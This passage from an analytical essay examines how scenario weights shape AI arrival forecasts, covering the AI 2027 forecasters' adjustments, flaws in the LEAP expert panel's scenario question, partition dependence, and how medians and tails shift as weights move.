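Halstead's cut in effect adds another component, a slower regime that he does not describe. Suppose he kept six-sevenths of the weight on his model and gave one-seventh to a regime in which no automated coder arrives before 2030. The overall chance of one by January 2030 would fall from 70% to 60%. To match his figure for 2035 as well, the chance of an automated coder by then would have to be perhaps 20% to 30% in the slower regime. If one could arrive before 2030 in the slower regime, that regime would need more than one-seventh of the weight.

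Lifland also made his forecast later, for unknown mistakes in the model and because a shortage of training data might hold back progress. He made a smaller adjustment than in 2025 because he considered the new model better tested. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier. He had compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and judged that progress was running at about 75% of its pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues published these final forecasts:

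| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians differ by about two years and the 90th percentiles by 40 years. The final adjustment can therefore matter most in the tail, where the forecaster explains the number least.

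Judgement can also far outweigh a model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of running an Epoch AI model on inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, who took part in a forecasting tournament on existential risks. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. If their final view were a weighted average of this model and other considerations, the model's weight could be at most about 7%, and only if the other considerations implied no chance at all. The superforecasters weren't contradicting themselves, because they had forecast the inputs without endorsing the model.

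### The regime outside the forecast

All three August 2026 forecasts are conditional on AI progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". They allow for technical and economic limits, such as slower growth in computing power, but exclude a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. In earlier documents, the forecasters had implied that they adjusted for a deliberate slowdown, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed it wouldn't happen.

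A reader who wants to know when an automated coder will actually arrive has to supply the missing weight. If *s* is the probability of a deliberate slowdown, F(t) is the published chance of arrival by date *t*, and G(t) is the chance if there is a slowdown, then

actual chance by *t* = (1 − s) × F(t) + s × G(t).

For example, suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent an automated coder before 2030. Halstead's 60% then falls to 45%, a larger change than the adjustment he made for everything missing from the model.

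It makes sense to keep this regime separate because the AI Futures Project also proposes policies to slow AI development, and people deciding whether to adopt them need to know what would happen otherwise. But the condition easily gets left out when someone quotes a median. It still applied in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts and all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

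### Free parameters

A modeller chooses so many inputs that she may be able to get whatever answer she already believes. titotal counted nine parameters in the accelerating version of the April 2025 time horizon model, while METR's record at the time had eleven data points. Another reader argued that if small changes in the inputs change the result a lot, and modellers pick the inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand.

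Some inputs closely follow the modeller's impressions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, as he assumed, this change brings the automated coder forward by about six months.

Lifland accepted that he had probably tuned the inputs to his beliefs to some extent, and that the large number of inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he argued that people can't avoid judgements about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school takes on a large cost now for benefits spread over a career. If she ignores AI because the forecasts are speculative, she is in effect assuming that it will come late. He saw the choice as between intuition alone and intuition combined with a model that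 others can inspect. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a notice to their forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found problems in the time horizon model. Correcting them, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Nobody could have found those errors in an unexplained guess, but the original graphs had looked much more solid than they were.

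Publishing a weight is less useful than publishing code, because readers can't check a weight for bugs. They can change 45% to 20% and rerun the model, but the result won't show which weight is better. As a partial safeguard, forecasters can make their judgements without seeing how those judgements affect the forecast. Lifland did this when he estimated how hard successive increases in the time horizon would be, and his estimates didn't match the curve in his own model.

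## Scenario probabilities from expert panels, and scenarios published without probabilities

The weights in the AI 2027 forecasts came from two or three people who had also built the models. An expert panel averages the judgement of hundreds of people, most of whom have no model to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute started one in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and surveys its members every month.

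### The panel and its three scenarios

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. They put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

One question described three states that AI might have reached by the end of 2030. The question's full text ran to more than three pages, and this table gives part of it.

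| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | AI reviews the literature well but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | AI cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
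| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Slowly make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

The scenarios cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's salary.

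The average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Superforecasters gave 14% to rapid progress. The public gave it 26%, more than the experts did, although on most of the panel's questions the public expected less progress than the experts.

Individual estimates varied widely around the averages. Half of the experts put the probability of rapid progress between 10% and 30%, and a tenth put it at 50% or more. One wrote that the rapid scenario was "unhinged". Another thought it essentially described artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expected by about 2030. Experts who favoured slow progress mentioned energy, training data and the need for a new kind of AI. Those who favoured rapid progress pointed to steady gains from larger models and the possibility that AI would improve itself. Robotics was the limitation that the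 panel agreed on most.

### Three scenarios and four growth regimes

The slow and rapid progress scenarios don't necessarily correspond to a plateau and an acceleration, so these figures can't be read directly as weights on growth regimes. Murphy and colleagues describe the 28% for slow progress as the chance that progress will plateau at close to current levels, but the scenario they gave the panel includes a good deal of growth.

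The software jobs can be roughly compared with METR's time horizon. The table extends GPT-5's horizons from August 2025, when the first survey was ending, to the end of 2030, 64 months later. The last column compares the extended horizons with the software part of each scenario.

| Doubling time after August 2025 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further growth | 2.3 hours | 26 minutes | Slow |
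| 36 months | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | Slow |
| 7 months | 32 working weeks | 6 working weeks | Moderate |
| 4 months | 75 working years | 14 working years | Rapid |

The slow scenario covers both a plateau and a severe slowdown. Trend continuation could mean moderate or rapid progress, depending on which trend continues, and neither requires doubling times to shorten. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, so they match only loosely, but accounting for that difference would not turn the slow scenario into a plateau.

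The panel's written reasons show the same ambiguity, with two experts matching similar forecasts to different scenarios. One argued that if METR's trend held, AI would be doing tasks weeks or months long by 2030, and considered this mostly the moderate scenario. The other expected much the same task lengths from the same trend but used them to support the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised several objections to the question, thought the slow scenario was much too ambitious to be the lowest option. In a comment on a post by titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, Bouchard put the chance of AI having that scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. One reason was that the scenario included household robots, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Some panelists thought AI had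 already reached the slow scenario. At least the software part looks modest now, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours in February 2026.

The question asks which of the three scenarios is the best match, so someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose it, and someone who expects more than the rapid scenario has to choose that one. Every possible future is therefore assigned to one of the three, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Each scenario is a long list of details that will almost certainly not all come true, so if the scenarios were taken literally, all three probabilities would be close to zero. The first version of the paper left out the phrase "best match" when it reported the 23%, and the institute agreed to restore it.

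### A share of votes and a probability

The wording had a more serious problem. Murphy and colleagues asked the panel what percentage of LEAP panelists, surveyed at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. The original paper nonetheless said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world resembling the rapid scenario.

An election forecast has the same two kinds of number. A candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. For the AI question, let *p* be the probability that progress is rapid, *a* the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share who will choose it if it isn't. The expected share of votes is

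expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Three people with very different views can therefore give the same answer.

| | Probability of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0% | – | 24% | 24% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Carla | 40% | 60% | 0% | 24% |

Anna is sure that progress won't be rapid but thinks that about a quarter of the panel are enthusiasts who will say it was. Carla thinks rapid progress is quite likely but expects many panelists to deny it. Both answer 24%, so a reader can't infer from that number how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is.

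titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that the paper mixed up three questions. The main text gave the probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the survey itself requested a percentage of panelists. In his example, someone believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to declare progress rapid 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her probability of that verdict is 23% of 90% plus 77% of 20%, or 36%.

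Ben's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute penalises the squared error, as titotal reports, he should give his average, 24%. If it penalised the absolute error, he should give his median, 10%, because he thinks there is an 80% chance that only a tenth of the panel will choose "rapid".

titotal doubts that many respondents worked any of this out. They had just read three pages of scenarios, and nothing at the end reminded them of the question. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had misread it. If the paper's own authors confused the three questions, titotal argues, many respondents probably did too, and nobody can now tell which one each person answered.

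The institute corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that launched the project. But it defended the design. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and without an agreed answer the institute could not score a direct question. It can count panelists' votes instead. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own view from the panel's, and the institute can reward him for predicting their answers correctly. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that point about the paper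 as a whole.

Karger explains why a forecasting project would want to ask the question, but the answer still can't be used as a weight, because a forecaster can predict the vote perfectly without revealing how likely they think rapid progress is. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly, then adding questions about the panel's verdict that the institute can score.

### How far the 23% might be off

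With one more assumption, the size of the error can be estimated. Suppose a fraction *e* of panelists will misjudge what happened, and their votes will split evenly between the two wrong scenarios. Then *a* is 1 − e and *b* is e/2, and the formula becomes

expected share = p + (3e/2) × (1/3 − p).

The second term pulls every reported share towards one third. If 30% of panelists misjudge, the reported shares of 28%, 49% and 23% correspond to probabilities of about 24%, 62% and 15%, so correcting for misjudgment shifts weight from the two outer scenarios to the middle one.

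That correction applies only to experts who answered the question as written, not to those who gave their own probability. Under the assumed pattern of mistakes, the average expert's probability of rapid progress is between 15% and 23%. A different pattern would give a different range. If panelists tend to play down progress, as Carla expects, the probability could be higher than the share.

A later survey suggests that many people did give their own probability. The panel saw the three scenarios again in February 2026, in a shortened form of a questionnaire that asked how likely each scenario was to be the experts' most common choice. Among the 231 experts who answered, the median for rapid progress was 20% and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%, the same as in the first survey. People who carefully distinguished a scenario's share of votes from its probability of winning would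 probably have changed their answers. This isn't conclusive, because the experts' views of AI may have shifted in the eight months between surveys and cancelled out the effect of the new wording.

### The forecasts of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of surveying the panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey repeated a question from the first one about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet.

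In 2025 the average expert gave a 63% chance of level 8 or above, which rose to 70% in 2026. Among people who answered both times, the expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Some individual forecasts changed much more, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by that much.

The new questions on time horizons are more informative about growth regimes. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon.

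Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in the middle of 2030 takes only one and a quarter doublings, or nearly three years for each. An expert with both of these medians must put less than half of her probability on the seven-month trend continuing or speeding up, because otherwise her median date for eight hours would be 2027. Her dates imply that a slowdown gets the largest weight, though she may not think of herself as forecasting one. The median superforecaster's date for eight hours was 2028, much closer to the trend. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, almost what the experts expected for December.

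Dates like these can be checked against METR's test results, which avoids arguments about what counts as slow or rapid. Readers can also use the dates to work out weights that the experts never stated. But each date covers one narrow skill, while the scenarios try to describe AI as a whole.

The survey's AGI question again relied on the panel's verdict, but this time the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. AGI here meant a commercially available AI that can do better than about nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the probability at 80%. The median forecast for the year it would happen, if it did, was 2050.

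The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls after 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it arrives this century, or 60% overall, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. The 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century works like a permanent plateau in a mixture of arrival dates.

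### Partition dependence

The choice of scenarios can influence the probabilities people assign to them. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this *partition dependence* in a 2005 paper in *Management Science*. They proposed that people who receive a list of possible outcomes start by giving each one the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers stay too close to an even split.

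Fox and Clemen tested this in five studies by dividing the same uncertain event or quantity into different categories for different groups of people. A range of values received more total probability when the list split it into several categories than when it appeared as one, although the total should not depend on how the list divides the range. The effect appeared both for separate events and for numbers on a continuous scale. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, showed it too.

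Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found something similar in 1978, when they showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people should have moved the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. One explanation was that people forget causes they can't see. Fox and Clemen found that forgetting, vague categories and guesses about what the experimenter wanted could not fully explain their own results.

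Applied to growth regimes, a simple version of the effect is

reported probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × (1/n),

where *n* is the number of options and λ measures how strongly the even split attracts the answer. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance of a plateau, 20% of a slowdown, 50% of trend continuation and 25% of acceleration, and that λ is 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show how the list changes her answers.

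| Options on the list | Plateau | Slowdown | Trend continuation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four regimes | 13% | 22% | 40% | 25% |
| Acceleration split into two equally likely kinds | 11% | 20% | 38% | 31% |
| Plateau and slowdown merged into "slow" | 28% for both together | | 43% | 28% |

She considers a plateau very unlikely, but because it is one of four options on the list, it gets more than twice the weight it should. Acceleration gets the right weight only because her belief happens to equal a quarter. Even if her beliefs stay the same, acceleration's total rises by six points if the survey's designer splits it into "AI acquires general skills" and "AI speeds up research". Merging the two pessimistic regimes lowers their total from 35% to 28%.

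A list with one plateau option and one acceleration option therefore pulls respondents towards giving both the same probability, whatever the evidence for each, even though the list looks balanced. The pull is largest for the regime that the respondent finds least plausible, and that regime often determines the tail of a forecast of arrival dates.

The panel's results fit this account but don't prove it. An even split across three scenarios would give each 33%. The public's 26% for rapid progress is closest to that, followed by the experts' 23% and the superforecasters' 14%. If the public knows least about AI, partition dependence would explain why it gave rapid progress more weight than the experts did, despite its usual caution. But misjudged votes also pull answers towards a third, and the public may have found the rapid scenario more believable. The institute could test this by giving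 randomly chosen panelists different lists, such as one with a true plateau below the slow scenario.

A forecaster can reduce the effect by answering the question twice with different lists and reconciling the results, or by forecasting a number, such as the time horizon in 2030, before seeing any categories. Lifland and Jurkovic's weights were far from an even split, but their list had no plateau scenario, so a plateau received no weight.

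### Government scenarios for 2030

Governments more often publish scenarios without probabilities. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out four trajectories for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These nearly match the four growth regimes. The OECD presents all four as plausible, without ranking or weighting them.

For the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios for AI in 2030. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it, and how countries cooperate or compete. The scenarios combine these in different ways and have titles such as "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints". The office offered them for testing policies, not as predictions,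 and gave them no probabilities.

The OECD's trajectories would be fairly easy to weight, because progress must stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and the only difficulty is where to draw the lines. The British stories are harder to weight. Two of them can assume similar capabilities and differ in who controls the AI, and many combinations of the five uncertainties appear in none of them, so the probabilities of the five stories need not add up to 100%. To build a mixture, an analyst would have to group all possible futures by the story they most resemble, as the LEAP question does.

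### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have also argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* the following year. Policymakers have to judge risk, which depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it is. Schneider argued that if the experts who wrote the scenarios did not estimate probabilities, people who knew less would do so.

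Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, two of the scenarios' authors, replied that probability as used in the natural sciences did not apply to the future of societies. Nobody can rerun a century of economic growth and count the outcomes, the way a physicist can repeat a measurement. Emissions also depend on decisions that people, including the scenarios' readers, have yet to make. They saw the scenarios as a way to show what would follow from different choices.

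Forecasters routinely give probabilities for single events, and others can score them across many such events, so the fact that nobody can rerun the years to 2030 is not a good reason to leave probabilities out. The point about choices is stronger. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what would happen in each case, and an adviser's guess about what it will decide is of little use. But this applies only to scenarios that the reader controls, and a government can't choose whether month-long tasks turn out to be much harder for AI than week-long ones. The AI Futures Project already makes this distinction by leaving deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts.

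Later events give some support to Schneider's worry about what readers would do. RCP8.5, the highest of a newer set of emissions scenarios, carried no probability, and many studies gave it too much weight by presenting it as business as usual. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading because such high emissions had become increasingly unlikely.

Partition dependence suggests that readers will tend to spread probability evenly across unweighted AI scenarios. Someone who treats the OECD's four trajectories as equally likely gives a 50% chance that progress stalls or slows and a 25% chance that it accelerates. If the OECD had merged the stalling and slowing scenarios, the same reader would give each of those outcomes 33%. A list published without probabilities can therefore still imply some, which the people who chose the number of scenarios may never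 have intended.

There are still good reasons to withhold probabilities. A planner who sees a figure of 10% can end up ignoring a disastrous scenario that the exercise was meant to help her prepare for. The figure may also look much firmer than it is. Readers quoted LEAP's 23% as the experts' view of the future, but it was an average of answers that mostly ranged from 10% to 30%, and some respondents had misread the question. An organisation with dozens of member governments might also never agree on a number.

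Whether a planner needs probabilities depends on her decision. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion now to avoid a loss of £10 billion if AI progress is rapid. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of rapid progress is above 10%, so the government should make the same choice whether the right figure is 15% or 23%. If the preparation cost £2 billion, the threshold would be 20%, and the ambiguity in LEAP's question would be enough to change the decision. A planner doesn't need probabilities to choose a policy that works well in every scenario.

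### Combining scenarios with forecasts

An organisation can publish scenarios and assign probabilities to parts of them. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a workshop that combined scenarios with forecasting. People can use scenarios to identify which events matter, and forecasters can then estimate how likely those events are without giving a probability to a whole scenario.

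Forecasters can also estimate what would follow from each scenario. In February 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert expected the American economy to grow annually from 2025 to 2030 by 2.3% with slow AI progress, 3.0% with moderate progress and 4.0% with rapid progress. A reader who disagrees with the panel about AI can keep these estimates and change the weights. With the panel's original shares of 28%, 49% and 23%, the weighted average is 3.0%. With weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, it is 3.4%.

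The experts' direct forecast, with no scenario specified, had a median of 2.7%. Medians don't combine exactly, and these come from different people's answers, so the 0.3-point gap doesn't prove a contradiction. But a forecaster can check her own numbers for the same kind of discrepancy. If her overall forecast is lower than her scenarios imply, she either gives rapid progress less weight than she stated or doesn't fully believe her estimate of its effect.

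## How far the forecast moves when the weights move

How much a reader's disagreement with a forecaster's weights matters depends on which summary statistic the reader takes from the distribution. The same change in weights can barely affect one statistic and move another by years.

With central inputs, the accelerating curve in the AI 2027 model reaches Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder after 37 months, the steady curve after 73 and the slowing curve after 168. Lifland gives them weights of 45%, 45% and 10% respectively.

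### The chance of arrival by a fixed date

The probability of arrival by a given date is a weighted sum, so it changes in proportion to the weights. If a forecaster moves a weight of δ from the steady curve to the accelerating one, then

change in F(t) = δ × (F₁(t) − F₂(t)),

where F₁ is the chance of arrival by *t* on the accelerating curve and F₂ is the chance on the steady one.

These figures assume that the time to arrival on each curve has a lognormal spread of 0.5, close to what Lifland's uncertainty about the first doubling time produces. About two-thirds of the runs on a curve then take between 0.6 and 1.65 times its median. The chance of arrival within 36 months, or by April 2028, is 48% on the accelerating curve and 8% on the steady one. Moving ten points of weight from the steady curve to the accelerating one therefore adds four percentage points to the overall chance, and the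 first ten raise it from 25% to 29%.

Moving ten points of weight from one curve to another changes the chance of any event by at most ten points, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points. For these two curves the largest change is five points, at about 52 months. The change is smaller at much earlier dates, when AI has probably not arrived on either curve, and at much later dates, when it probably has on both.

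### Why the median can jump

The median has no such limit. Suppose each curve had a single exact arrival date. The cumulative probability would be 45% after 37 months and 90% after 73, so the median would be 73 months. If the forecaster moved six percentage points of weight from the steady curve to the accelerating one, the cumulative probability at 37 months would be 51%, and the median would drop by three years, to 37 months. Moving only four points would leave the median at 73 months.

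With a spread of 0.5 on each curve, the same six points move the median only from about 57 months to 54. To see why, take two components with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. The median *m* is the date at which

wF₁(m) + (1 − w)F₂(m) = ½.

The left-hand side has to stay at one half when *w* changes. Raising *w* slightly adds F₁(m) − F₂(m) per unit of weight, and an earlier median has to take the same amount away. Differentiating gives

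dm/dw = −(F₁(m) − F₂(m))/f(m),

where f(m) is the density of the mixture at the median, or how much probability it gains per month around that date. The same formula works with three curves if the third keeps its weight.

At 57 months, the probability of arrival is 80% under the accelerating curve and 31% under the steady curve, a difference of 49 percentage points. Moving one percentage point of weight from the steady curve to the accelerating curve therefore raises the mixture's probability by about half a point. Because the mixture gains about one point a month, that shift brings the forecast forward by about half a month, and a six-point shift brings it forward by about three months.

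The median jumps in the single-date version because no probability lies between 37 and 73 months, so f(m) is zero there. With an intermediate spread of 0.2, the median lies in the dip between two peaks, and shifting six points of weight moves it from 58 months to 51. A forecaster who is less sure about the doubling time therefore gets a median that depends less on her weights.

### What ten points do to the rest of the distribution

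The next table keeps the spread of 0.5 and moves ten points at a time from Lifland's original weights.

| Ten points moved | Chance within 36 months | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 57 months | 146 months |
| Steady to accelerating | 29% | 52 months | 140 months |
| Steady to slowing | 24% | 60 months | 182 months |
| Accelerating to slowing | 20% | 66 months | 184 months |
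| Steady to a permanent plateau | 24% | 60 months | none |

Moving ten points of weight from the steady curve to the slowing curve, which doubles the slowing curve's weight, delays the median by three months and the 90th percentile by three years. Someone who reads only the median would hardly notice the change, and couldn't tell whether the ten points had gone to a slowdown or to a permanent plateau, since both give a median of 60 months.

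The weight on acceleration mainly affects the early part of the forecast. Raising it from 0% to 90%, with the slowing curve kept at 10%, moves the median from 78 months to 40 and raises the chance of arrival within 36 months from 7% to 43%. That weight therefore matters most to people preparing for an early arrival, while the weights on slowdown and plateau matter more for judging how late it could be.

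### Average growth follows the fastest regime

When a forecast concerns how much AI will have improved by a given year, the average across scenarios can be badly misleading. The weights and growth figures below are invented. The growth figures correspond to zero, five, ten and twenty doublings in five years.

| Growth regime | Weight | Growth over five years | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
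| Plateau | 10% | 1× | 0.1 |
| Slowdown | 30% | 32× | 9.6 |
| Trend continuation | 50% | 1,024× | 512 |
| Acceleration | 10% | 1,048,576× | 104,858 |

The average growth is about 105,000-fold, and 99.5% of it comes from the regime with a 10% weight. The median is 1,024-fold.

The average and the median are sensitive to different weights. If the forecaster moves half of acceleration's ten points to trend continuation, the average falls by half, to about 53,000, and the median stays at 1,024. If she instead moves 15 points from trend continuation to slowdown, the median drops to 32, but the average falls by less than 0.2%.

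The average can also appear to accelerate when no regime does. Suppose every regime doubles at a constant rate, with the fastest doubling every three months. Average growth in the first year is 4.3-fold, equivalent to a doubling time of 5.7 months. The equivalent doubling time falls to 3.6 months over five years and 3.3 months over ten, because the fastest regime makes up a growing share of the total.

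Averaging the number of doublings avoids this. It gives 8.5 doublings, or growth of about 360-fold, and moving five percentage points of weight from trend continuation to acceleration adds half a doubling. The right average depends on what it is used for. The average of 8.5 doublings is better if each doubling matters equally, but if the damage from an AI system grew in proportion to its capability, the expected damage would depend almost entirely on the 10% regime.

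### The same move compared with other inputs

The forecast also depends on modeling choices other than the weights. The next table returns to the three curves and changes one choice at a time. Critics or forecasters have proposed most of these alternatives.

| Choice | Alternative | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All original inputs | – | 57 months |
| Weight on acceleration, 45% | 30% | 64 months |
| | 60% | 50 months |
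| Ratio between doublings on the accelerating curve, 0.9 | 0.95 | 65 months |
| | 0.85 | 50 months |
| Time horizon needed, 20,000 hours | 240 hours | 38 months |
| Length of the first doubling, 4.5 months | 3.5 months | 44 months |
| | 7 months | 88 months |

The shape of the accelerating curve matters about as much as 30 points of weight. A forecaster who carefully justifies a 45% weight on acceleration, but picks a shape parameter of 0.9 because it seems reasonable, has left a similarly important choice unjustified. The doubling time matters more than either. Switching from METR's fast recent trend to its slower long-run trend adds 44 months to the forecast, more than cutting the weight on acceleration from 90% to zero does.

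Lifland and Jurkovic's forecasts illustrate this. Jurkovic gave acceleration 40% instead of 45%, which shifts the forecast in this example by about two and a half months. His much lower threshold shifts it by 18 months.

The threshold also changes how much the weights matter. With Jurkovic's threshold of 240 hours, the curves reach it after only about ten doublings, so they have less time to separate. Moving ten points of weight from steady to accelerating then brings the median forward by two months instead of five. The AI Futures Project's simple coding uplift model is even less sensitive, because it has only 4.2 doublings to cover.

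### The tests of May 2025

These examples leave out the speed-up from automated research, which affects every curve. In the May 2025 appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic, Lifland compared the effect of this speed-up with that of the acceleration built into the curves, which the weights describe. He reran his models without the built-in acceleration, without research automation, without either, and with the built-in acceleration always on from the start.

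He found that research automation mattered in both of his models, but that built-in acceleration mattered much more in the time horizon model than in the RE-Bench model. In a reply to titotal, he wrote that the revised models gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He estimated that the chance would be significantly lower, though still above 10%, for someone very confident that there was no built-in acceleration.

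The RE-Bench model is less sensitive to the weights because it extrapolates the time horizon over only five doublings, from roughly two and a half hours, when AI saturates the benchmark, to about 90 hours. It uses separate estimates for the remaining progress. Starting from Lifland's central doubling time of three months, the five doublings take 12 months on the accelerating curve, 15 on the steady one and 18 on the slowing one. Lifland trusted this model more, so the heavily criticized weights had little influence on the forecast he preferred.

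However, setting the weight on acceleration to zero would still have left some acceleration in the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic shortened the doubling time at saturation partly because growth might have sped up by then, and they used the shorter figure for all three curves. Removing research automation had a far larger effect. When titotal took it out of Lifland's original RE-Bench model, the median moved later by about four years.

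Lifland also measured how much each of his revisions moved the medians.

| Revision | Time horizon model | RE-Bench model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Acceleration can begin partway | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
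| New forecast of growth in research staff | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | 1 month later | 1 month later |

Only the second revision changed the scenario weights. It cut the share of runs that accelerate from the start by 20 percentage points, and moved the time horizon model's median less than half as far as the correction for diminishing returns did.

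The ratio has a smaller effect in the last row than in the previous example because Lifland widened the range of ratios without shifting its centre very far. Some runs then accelerated faster and others more slowly, and their effects on the median mostly cancelled out. An input with a small number in a table like this may still be important, because the number also depends on how the modeller changed the input.

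Together, the revisions moved the time horizon model's median by 18 months. They also moved the 10th percentile by six months, from October 2025 to April 2026, and the 90th percentile from 2039 to 2052. The most likely year changed from 2026 to 2027.

### A bug worth eighteen points

The coding error in the research speed-up shifted the median by about nine months. Delaying the median by nine months in the three-curve example would require cutting the weight on acceleration from 45% to 27%. The cut would probably have to be larger in the full model, because research automation brings the curves closer together. The model's developers later calculated that, with every input at its central value, the accelerating curve reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the steady one in September 2028. That gap is 20 months, compared with 36 without the adjustments.

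The bug also affected which curve looked more believable. titotal ran the model backwards to compare it with past data, and found that the steady curve matched METR's record reasonably well while the accelerating curve matched it poorly. The AI Futures Project reproduced this result, then fixed the bug and reran the test. The accelerating curve now fitted much better and the steady curve worse. The project admitted that the good fit was luck, since it hadn't run the model backwards before publication.

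Lowering the weight on acceleration because of the first test would have compensated for a mistake elsewhere in the program. Such a test can't separate errors in the weights from errors in the other inputs, because each backward run uses all of them.

### Switching acceleration off in the December 2025 model

The model that replaced this one uses a single number, *d*, instead of weights on separate curves. Values of *d* below 1 mean acceleration. A reader who set *d* to 1 on the model's website, so that every doubling needed the same increase in effective compute, got a forecast of an automated coder in 2042. The median of Lifland's own simulations was late 2030.

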